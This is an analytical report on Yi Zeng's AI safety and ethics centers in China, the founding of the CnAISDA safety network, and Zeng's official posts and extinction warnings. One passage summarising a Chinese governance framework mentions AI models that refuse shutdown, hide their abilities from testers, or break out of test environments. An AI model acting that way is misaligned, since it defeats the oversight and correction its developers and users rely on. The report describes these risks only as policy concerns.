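| Outcome | Evidence to look for | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A successor takes over | A new director on the team page; governance papers from the Institute without Zeng | None known |
| The center moves with Zeng | A similar center at Renmin; the AGILE Index and its staff under Renmin's name | A country comparison credited to Renmin and Beijing-AISI, with Lu among its writers |
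| It survives in name only | A website that stays online without new staff or publications | A team page with old entries, though it was already out of date before the appointment |
| Zeng holds both posts | New papers that list both Renmin and the Institute | The team page still names him at the Institute |

The second and third outcomes could easily happen together, which looks most likely so far. Zeng would do his governance work at Renmin and Beijing-AISI, while the Institute kept a center with a website and little new research. Leaving the website online is easier than closing the center, which would require a decision and possibly an awkward conversation with its founder. Some of Zeng's biographies had already stopped listing the Center for Long-term AI, without any announcement that it had closed.

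The Institute could still appoint a successor. Only four months passed between the first report of the appointment and the conference's 2026 report, and a research institute could easily take longer than that to choose a new director. The Institute also has a reason to keep the center open, because AI governance has become more important to the Chinese government since the center began. If it does appoint someone, that person's own publications will matter more than the job title, because a director who mostly signed papers that Zeng's group had written would leave the center as dependent on him as before.

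The next edition of the AGILE Index should be the clearest evidence of how far the center depends on Zeng. If the Institute publishes it under another lead author, the center will have shown that it can do its main job without its founder. If it comes from Renmin or Beijing-AISI with Zeng as first author, the index will have moved with him. If there is no new edition, the most likely reason is that the people who know how to make it no longer work together.

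## The contest to represent China among AI safety institutes

In 2024 several Chinese groups tried to become China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that other governments were setting up, and Yi Zeng's group was one of the earliest. This is a good test of his centers' influence, because foreign governments wanted to deal with an institution rather than just a well-known scientist.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works on the risks of advanced AI, often by testing models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit in England that China also attended. The fullest account of what China did next is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Communist Party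 documents.

### From Zeng's network to the Paris launch

At BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea of a Chinese safety institute. On 19 June Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" on X and called it "complementary" to the institutes abroad. The network's website was only in English, named no leaders and mostly linked to work its listed members had already done. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), the full version of the IAPS paper on possible Chinese partners, Elmgren and Guest give these as reasons to doubt that the network was a real hub. They attributed it to Zeng partly because its web address resembled those of his other organizations.

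In July the Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University publicly argued for a Chinese AI safety institute. That month Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance center and a local security testing center launched the Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory, with support from two city agencies. Beijing-AISI was founded in September, though its own profiles don't give the date.

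Zeng also spoke at the United Nations that September. One of his slides showed a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. The name is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA, the official network, adopted five months later. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) adds that a website with the same Chinese name was already online in September 2024, though it named no people or organizations. Zeng seems to have been close to the process; he may have been proposing the national network himself or may have known what others were planning.

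In October Beijing-AISI hosted a meeting with the British institute. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, a November 2024 article by Elmgren and Guest, described the Beijing and Shanghai bodies as "vying for a promotion to the national level". Elmgren and Guest thought Yao would be a natural choice to lead a Chinese institute. They also mentioned the heads of three state-backed laboratories, Yaodong Yang of Peking University, and two people with long international experience, Zeng and Tsinghua's Xue Lan. China was not among the ten members of an international network of safety institutes that met in San Francisco that November.

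CnAISDA's website appeared shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It listed ten experts, no director and eight member institutions:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation
- BAAI
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao founded
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

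Beijing-AISI and the new Shanghai laboratory were both missing.

Tsinghua people led CnAISDA's launch in Paris on 11 February. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2025), whose dean, Xue, chaired the meeting, reports in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* that it organized the event with the Qi Zhi Institute. Four of the eight distinguished guests listed in the report were from Tsinghua. Zeng was not among the eight, although the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent representatives. CnAISDA also gave a Tsinghua address and telephone number.

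### What each contender brought

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* is useful for comparing the contenders because it was finished in October 2024, before anyone outside the process knew the result. It recommended five bodies to foreign safety institutes: CAICT for evaluations, Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research and cooperation, the national standards committee TC260 for standards, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and BAAI for international cooperation.

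Neither the International Research Center nor the Center for Long-term AI was among the five or had an entry in the paper's longer survey. This is partly because Elmgren and Guest generally left out academic groups unless they had unusually close links to policymakers, and required more than one sign of relevant work. They did discuss Beijing-AISI and Zeng's network in a short section on new bodies that might be hoping for official recognition. They had seen little activity from any of these bodies but thought the groups could become promising partners once they were better established.

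The table shows roughly what each contender could offer when the government was making its choice.

| Contender | Research and testing | Ties to government | Senior figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Policy research at Xue's institute; technical research elsewhere in the university | Advisers to the State Council and ministries | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying |
| CAICT | AI evaluations for outside clients since 2018 | Part of the industry ministry | Yu Xiaohui, Wei Liang |
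| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A widely used testing platform and a benchmark that covers weapons risks | State-backed; city agencies supported its joint governance laboratory | Zhou Bowen |
| BAAI | A testing platform, mainly for capabilities | Money from the city and the science ministry | Huang Tiejun, Zhang Hongjiang |
| Zeng's bodies | Papers on model safety; an assessment system in development | A city bureau; Zeng's seat on a science ministry committee | Yi Zeng |

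Comparable staff numbers for these groups could not be established. Zeng's ethics center lists 21 people. For scale, the British institute started with about £50 million a year and soon had more than 100 full-time staff.

CAICT was well ahead of Zeng's group in testing. In early 2024 it asked eight language models 7,343 questions on subjects ranging from dangerous chemicals to gender bias. It also manages an industry alliance, which gives it regular contact with the companies whose models it tests. But CAICT published its scores without identifying the models. Beijing-AISI's ForesightSafety Bench is more useful to outsiders because it names the models it tested, but it came out a year after the Paris launch.

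Some of the Chinese tests would be awkward for a foreign partner to adopt. BAAI's platform checks whether a model helps with crimes or cyberattacks, but also whether it produces content "harmful to the national image". A body that wanted to represent China abroad therefore needed engineers as well as people who could explain such differences.

Tsinghua had several such people. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, and Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. Fu is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the science ministry committee on which Zeng served. Zeng had spoken at many of the same international meetings as these three, but none of his Beijing organizations had a second person of that rank.

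If a British official wanted to discuss a joint test while Yao was traveling, Xue or Fu could take the meeting, whereas only junior staff could stand in for Zeng at his ethics center.

### Whether size decided it

A shortage of senior people probably hurt Zeng's chances of a leading role, but size alone is a poor explanation for Beijing-AISI's exclusion, because the Shanghai governance laboratory was also left out despite having a much larger institution behind it. In both cities, the established institution got a seat instead of the newly created safety body.

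Safety expertise wasn't decisive either. Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising member because it had played only a small part in international AI policy. It belongs to the industry ministry and supports more than 20 organizations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest CCID may have joined to handle coordination or to advocate for AI development as a balance to safety.

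Singer and colleagues argue that a network suited the government because it avoided choosing among rival institutions, required no new agency, and let China join international discussions without deciding who would test models at home. Canada, France and India had already divided the job among existing organizations, so China had recent examples to follow. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it, and no official seems to have given the reasons publicly.

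The network gained another advantage in March 2025, when the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American trade and technology transfers with listed organizations. A national institute based at BAAI would have had trouble working with Americans within weeks of its launch, while CnAISDA could carry on through its seven other members.

Although CnAISDA is a network, Tsinghua came close to winning the contest. It provided the contact details, many of the speakers and the host for the launch. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT had better testing records than Tsinghua's policy institute, so Tsinghua evidently didn't earn this position through testing. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad, and Tsinghua already ran an annual international forum on AI governance and unofficial talks with American experts.

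I think neither Beijing-AISI nor its Shanghai rival became the national institute because the government wanted to avoid choosing one institution. Making Tsinghua the hub instead of Zeng's group was a separate decision, which I think is better explained by Tsinghua's several senior figures and its experience organizing dialogues. A larger staff at the ethics center would have made little difference unless it included someone of Xue's standing.

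Calling this a loss for Zeng may also be too strong, since he joined CnAISDA's leadership and his host, the Institute of Automation, got a seat. The Institute had no entry of its own in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, and Zeng is the only one of its scientists Singer and colleagues discuss, so his reputation may have helped it get in. But the Institute is also a major state AI laboratory and could have joined without him.

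If Zeng did bring the Institute into CnAISDA, its place there is less secure now that he has been appointed at Renmin University, which is not a founding member. The Institute would presumably keep its formal seat but would need another scientist to speak for it on safety. Zeng might stay on as an individual expert.

### CnAISDA since Paris

CnAISDA's first big event after the launch was a three-hour session at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the conference, the session was the first of the event's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. Huo Fupeng, who heads a center at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA with government support. Tsinghua had reported this in February, but no official had publicly confirmed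 it before. Concordia AI named Yao, Xue and the heads of CAICT and CCID among the notable participants, but not Zeng. More than 20 experts took part, so he may have been there.

The session also produced updated voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. CAICT led the work and presented the commitments with Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CCID and others, according to its announcement, which the Chinese security news site Secrss republished. Companies promise, among other things, to test models before release, protect training data and disclose limitations. The new version adds a promise to cooperate internationally and puts more emphasis on preventing misuse in high-risk areas. CAICT had released the original commitments in December 2024, before CnAISDA existed, so the network mainly gave a member's project a national platform.

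In autumn 2025, CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article with the same authors as the Carnegie paper. By those measures it was weaker than Zeng's ethics center, which at least has researchers. Its authority comes from its members and from the government's decision to let it speak for China.

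Tsinghua was still CnAISDA's hub in July 2026. On 18 July CnAISDA held a closed evening meeting at the World AI Conference, with more than 70 participants, including visitors from Britain, the United States and India. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), a report by Xue's institute, lists four co-hosts, three of them parts of Tsinghua. Three of the four named speakers were also from Tsinghua, and the fourth was from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yao described his team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, so Tsinghua now has more to offer on testing too. The report doesn't mention Zeng, but it still lists the Institute of Automation among CnAISDA's founders.

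CnAISDA is no longer the only new channel for Chinese AI diplomacy. Two days before that meeting, China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Its members are governments, including those of Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, whereas CnAISDA connects research institutions. The two could work side by side, but the Shanghai organization gives Chinese officials a forum that doesn't depend on Tsinghua's professors.

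The Chinese government still has no evaluator with clear authority to test advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), which lists CnAISDA with eight government, Party and military bodies that have an interest in AI risk. CAICT is an obvious candidate. It opened registration for a new round of safety tests in 2026, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Beijing-AISI now has a public benchmark and could compete for some of this work, which it could hardly have done in 2024.

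### Zeng's role at the World Internet Conference

Zeng has a clearer position at the World Internet Conference, whose AI safety program he leads with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The conference became an international organization in July 2022. Its six founders included Alibaba, Tencent and the agency that manages China's internet domain names.

The program gives Zeng access to institutions that his own centers could not easily bring together. The World Internet Conference lists 24 participating members, including Alibaba, Tencent, Lenovo, China's three big telephone companies and CAICT. It also lists 12 invited experts, including Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yaodong Yang, and the AI company MiniMax as an observer. Renmin University was already a member in July 2025, so it had a formal connection to Zeng's work before his appointment there became public. It is unclear whether that connection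 led to the job.

Zeng's program overlaps with CnAISDA in people and ideas. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory are members of CnAISDA and are also involved in Zeng's program. CnAISDA's founding document proposes a global system centered on the United Nations in which safety institutes share knowledge, and the program's 2025 report makes a similar proposal. A foreign government could take part in both, but only CnAISDA claims to represent China in talks with safety institutes.

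Zeng's position there also depends on another institution, the conference, which provides the members, the audience and some of the staff. If he stopped leading the program with Ó hÉigeartaigh, the conference could ask another scientist to replace him and would keep its members. His centers would lose one of their best routes to the companies that build AI.

### Who gets the credit abroad

Foreign reports cite Zeng much more readily than they cite his two original centers. The Carnegie paper profiles four notable figures who helped build CnAISDA, and he is the only one from outside Tsinghua. His profile mentions the Institute of Automation, his international work and Beijing-AISI, but neither the International Research Center nor the Center for Long-term AI. The paper's summary names only Yao, Xue and Fu as the main policy entrepreneurs. In AI Frontiers, the same authors again put those three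 first and list Zeng with three other leaders named on CnAISDA's website.

A year later the pattern was much the same. In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that warns about superhuman AI, published the memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Zeng appears in four of its 12 entries. The memo mentions the International Research Center once, in his job title, and cites none of the center's publications, not even the AGILE Index. It doesn't mention the Center for Long-term AI or Beijing-AISI.

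MIRI was collecting statements by officials and prominent people, so it had good reason to quote individuals. But it also quoted CnAISDA's website as the view of an institution, and misdated CnAISDA's founding to June 2025 instead of February. CnAISDA was less than 18 months old and had no known staff of its own. Its claim to speak for China evidently made MIRI more likely to quote it than an older center with a published index.

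The memo also introduced Zeng as director of the International Research Center in the same month that Chinese reports introduced him as a Renmin professor. If he has left the Institute, publications may keep naming him as the center's director for a while.

Two of Concordia AI's newsletters credit work linked to Zeng in different ways. *AI Safety in China #24* attributes a proposal for a UN-centered safety framework to an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, although Zeng's program wrote the conference's 2025 report on the subject. *AI Safety in China #26*, from 2026, credits the "Beijing AI Safety Institute", presumably Beijing-AISI, with a security audit tool for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. It lists the tool alongside work by Tsinghua and CAICT. This is a small example of one of Zeng's organizations getting credit in its own name for something other people could use.

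## Yi Zeng's public warnings and his official posts

Foreign readers mostly quote Yi Zeng rather than his centers, so his statements are a good place to look for signs of independence. Since 2023 he has repeatedly warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Over the same period he has advised the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the UN and two UN agencies on AI ethics. These roles might give him unusual freedom to speak or unusually good reasons to be careful.

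### Who holds the posts

| Post | Since | Run by |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group on AI in health | 2019 | World Health Organization (WHO) |
| National committee on AI governance, member | 2019 | Science ministry |
| Expert group on AI ethics | 2020 | UNESCO |
| AI section of the national science ethics committee, board member | 2020 | Chinese state |
| Ethics committee for information technology and AI, chair | 2021 | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
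| Expert group on putting UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation into practice | 2022 | UNESCO |
| Advisory body on AI | October 2023 | UN Secretary-General |

The start years, except the UN one, come from BrainCog's undated list of his outside posts. The Singapore Conference on AI confirms the science ministry, UN and WHO posts and the first UNESCO one, and Responsible AI UK confirms the state ethics post. The only source cited here for the academy post is BrainCog's list, which includes it twice under slightly different names.

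All seven posts belong to Zeng personally. When the Secretary-General announced the UN advisory body, he said its members would serve "in their personal capacity" (United Nations, 2023). The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists Zeng as director of his brain-inspired AI laboratory and mentions none of his centers. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, one of the ethics center's fellows abroad, was also a member, but as a professor at the University of Pretoria.

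Six of Zeng's seven posts began before April 2023, the date of the earliest known use of either original center's name. He kept several after he stopped being BAAI's ethics director. The centers therefore probably gained more from his posts than he did from the centers.

A center can also easily lose a seat that belongs to one person. The advisory body recommended a new scientific panel on AI, and the UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information center in Washington. Li (2026) reported in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists* that the two candidates from China were Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert. Both are on the final list in UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Zeng is not on that list, and his centers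 were not themselves entitled to a place.

Some of his roles could conflict. Since 2020 he has advised both UNESCO and China's national commission for UNESCO. If the two disagreed about AI and surveillance, for example, he would be advising both sides. Specialists often have such double roles, and there is no sign that his have conflicted.

### What he has said

- March 2023: Zeng signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models.
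- May 2023: He signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 18 July 2023: He told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He also said humans must always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons.
- October 2025: He backed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, released on 22 October.
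- February 2026: He told the Communist Party's main newspaper that it was better to slow down a little than to risk an irreversible disaster.
- 29 April 2026: He told a Washington panel, convened by Senator Bernie Sanders, that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe.
- 4 July 2026: At the World Peace Forum in Beijing, he repeated the extinction warning in nearly the words he had used in 2023. According to 观察者网, he added that people should never let AI make decisions for them.

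Zeng has given these warnings under several affiliations. He signed the extinction statement as director of his laboratory. The UN's summary of the Security Council meeting, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists only the Institute of Automation as his affiliation. He spoke on the Washington panel as dean of Beijing-AISI.

### Whether the centers joined him

No center is known to have endorsed these statements in its own name. The International Research Center reposted Zeng's Security Council speech as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). But the text credits him as its author and uses phrases such as "in my opinion", so it is better evidence that the center publicized his views than that it adopted them.

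The two original centers jointly reported the results of an online survey about the pause letter, covering 566 people across China, in the Center for Long-term AI's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). About 33% supported a six-month pause, either on systems more powerful than GPT-4 or on all large models. Another 31% opposed the letter's proposal, and 30% thought a pause would have no effect. Nearly 91% wanted ethics, safety and governance rules to be mandatory for every large model that serves the public.

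People who worked on large models were more doubtful about a pause, and 46% opposed it, but 81% supported mandatory rules. The sample was probably unrepresentative, because 92% of respondents already knew about giant AI models a few months after ChatGPT's release. Still, the survey gave foreign readers some early evidence of Chinese opinion, and the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, later compared it with its own survey of Chinese students.

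The centers explained the arguments for and against a pause without endorsing the letter, although Zeng had signed it and was the survey's first author. His three coauthors, Kang Sun, Enmeng Lu and Feifei Zhao, were all from his group. Zhao is not on the International Research Center's later team page but wrote on its behalf, so Zhao, the most likely successor to Zeng on the technical side, has at least some experience of governance work.

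Beijing-AISI's research supported one of Zeng's warnings more directly. On the Washington panel, he gave the institute some publicity by citing the 94 risk categories in its ForesightSafety Bench. His own interpretation was that each category had a counterpart in human behavior. He called AI a "mirror" of human society, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

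### How far he departs from the official line

Zeng and the Chinese government have held fairly similar views on the risk of losing control of AI since at least 2023. At the July 2023 Security Council meeting where Zeng spoke about nuclear weapons, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said humans must be able to stop it at critical moments, as MIRI records. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

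The official language has since become more specific. In a July 2026 speech printed in the People's Daily (2026), Xi asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions. Two months later, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), prepared under the guidance of China's internet regulator.

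The framework covers many of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers, including models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of a test environment into real computer systems. It also warns that AI could improve itself at a speed and in a direction that people cannot foresee or control. It calls for common rules on catastrophic risks and says AI must always remain under human control.

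Zeng still goes further than the framework on the pace of development. The framework makes promoting innovation its "first priority" and treats preventing risk as the starting point and goal of governance, but its principles include no ban on superintelligence. In October 2025, Zeng backed a statement calling for such a ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported it, according to a press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

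He is also less confident that anyone can guarantee control. On the Washington panel he cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing's work on the limits of mathematics and computation, and concluded that a provably safe AI may be impossible. That goes somewhat beyond their results, which rule out a general method for checking every program but not proofs of specific properties of a particular system. His practical conclusion, that researchers should make AI as safe as they can before moving ahead, doesn't depend on the mathematics.

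Zeng's warnings also differ, less obviously, from government policy on everyday uses of AI. A government plan from August 2025 aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). Zeng, an adviser, says people should never let AI decide for them, which gives him an obvious reason to question that plan, at least where AI would make decisions about medical care or public benefits. His reported remarks at the World Peace Forum don't mention the plan.

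These departures are weaker evidence of independence because Zeng didn't make them alone. Andrew Yao also signed the superintelligence statement, and on the Washington panel Zeng counted Xue Lan among its supporters. Yao and Xue both have close ties to the government. The People's Daily then interviewed Zeng about the subject, and China Daily published excerpts in English in *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a note that the views weren't necessarily its own. A senior Chinese scientist can evidently call for a halt to superintelligence, even though that isn't government policy.

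One reason may be that China can endorse much of the warning without changing its own plans. In the Chinese text of the interview (People's Daily, 2026), Zeng says the duty to prevent reckless development falls especially on developed countries with advanced technology. China officially calls itself a developing country, so Chinese readers would probably take this to mean mainly the United States. China Daily's English version refers to all countries with advanced AI technologies, which would include China.

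### Criticism by name

The clearest named cases concern products rather than policies. The 2019 facial recognition paper covers Megvii's classroom system, and ForesightSafety Bench covers DeepSeek's models.

When Zeng names Chinese policies in these recent statements, he praises them. In the February interview, he recommended China's Global AI Governance Initiative to other countries. On the Washington panel, after Xue answered a question about children, Zeng returned to it to praise new Chinese rules on chatbots that behave like people. He may well think the rules are good. But he also had a chance on the panel to describe a weakness in China's system, and only Xue, the chair of the national committee, acknowledged that the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there".

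Criticizing AI already in use in China may be riskier than warning about superintelligence. The New York Times reported that censors had removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and that state media had compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. It suggested that officials may be silencing pessimists because they are promoting AI as a source of growth. Researchers can warn about extinction without naming a company or blaming a ministry, but they would probably have to do one or the other in a study of crashes.

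### The argument that his posts weaken the centers

The case against having one leader with many official posts has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The Chinese government and the academy can end or decline to renew Zeng's Chinese posts.
2. Zeng wants to keep them, so he has a reason not to embarrass the government or the academy.
3. He decides, or strongly influences, what his centers publish.
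4. Nobody else at the centers has enough standing to publish an unwelcome conclusion without him.
5. The centers are therefore less likely to publish such a conclusion than they would be under a director with no official posts.

The first premise is probably true, though the terms of his appointments could not be established. The second is a reasonable guess about anyone in his position, but nothing here shows that he has held back a finding. The third and fourth fit the International Research Center well, because its Beijing staff are all junior to him and he may supervise some of its students. They fit the superalignment laboratory less well, because Liu Chao and Yaodong Yang have careers of their own.

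These premises aren't enough to support the conclusion, because it compares Zeng with a director who has no official posts. Such a director would still work for a state institute and apply for state grants, and might have more to fear from a complaint than a scientist the UN has invited to speak. The posts may therefore add little to the pressure any Chinese research director already faces. Having only one leader probably matters more, because with two or three directors, one could publish a finding that another had reason to avoid.

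One of Zeng's posts creates a more direct problem. In September 2021 the national committee on which he sits issued ethical norms for AI, with six basic and 18 specific requirements, according to the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology. He is also the first author of the AGILE Index of AI governance, so when the index assesses China, he is judging a system he helped design. A center with a second senior researcher could give that person the final word on China's score.

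### The reply that his standing lets the group speak

Zeng's defenders could answer that his warnings would get much less attention without his official posts. The Carnegie Endowment found that prominent Chinese scientists helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China by attending international meetings and signing the extinction statement, although economic growth still came first. A research engineer from the ethics center could hardly have done the same, and the People's Daily probably wouldn't have given a junior researcher space to argue for slowing down.

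This reply is convincing about Zeng, but it doesn't explain why the centers need to rely on him alone. A center can evidently have more than one leader even when one of them holds an official post. Xue has an even more senior post on the same national committee, yet Tsinghua doesn't depend on him alone. His institute, the Institute for AI International Governance, also published its own account of the Washington panel, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

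The posts can also make foreigners trust him less. Before the Washington panel, Fox News (2026) described Zeng and Xue as "Ministry of Science-linked officials". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticized Sanders for including scientists from China, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). "Officials" is misleading, since Zeng is a professor who sits on advisory committees. But when his posts become an obstacle, a center with no other well-known member has nobody to send in his place.

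### Independence from the state, the host and the director

The state seems to let Zeng speak freely about superintelligence, extinction and military AI, and he has used that freedom to support a ban that the government has not adopted. There is much less evidence that he or his centers could criticize a particular Chinese policy. The government's growing interest in loss of control doesn't settle how free he is, because he was giving these warnings at least three years before the 2026 framework and may have influenced it.

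His independence from his host institution is easier to see. The Institute of Automation evidently let him sign the extinction statement under the name of a laboratory there, and his message hardly changed after his appointment at Renmin. Criticizing the Institute's own AI models would be a harder test for the International Research Center, but ForesightSafety Bench covered only companies' models.

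The centers' independence from Zeng himself has the least evidence. The best evidence is their 2023 survey, which found that only a third of respondents supported a pause like the one he had called for. To his credit, Zeng, the survey's first author, was willing to publish an inconvenient result, but that doesn't show that his staff could have published it if he had objected.
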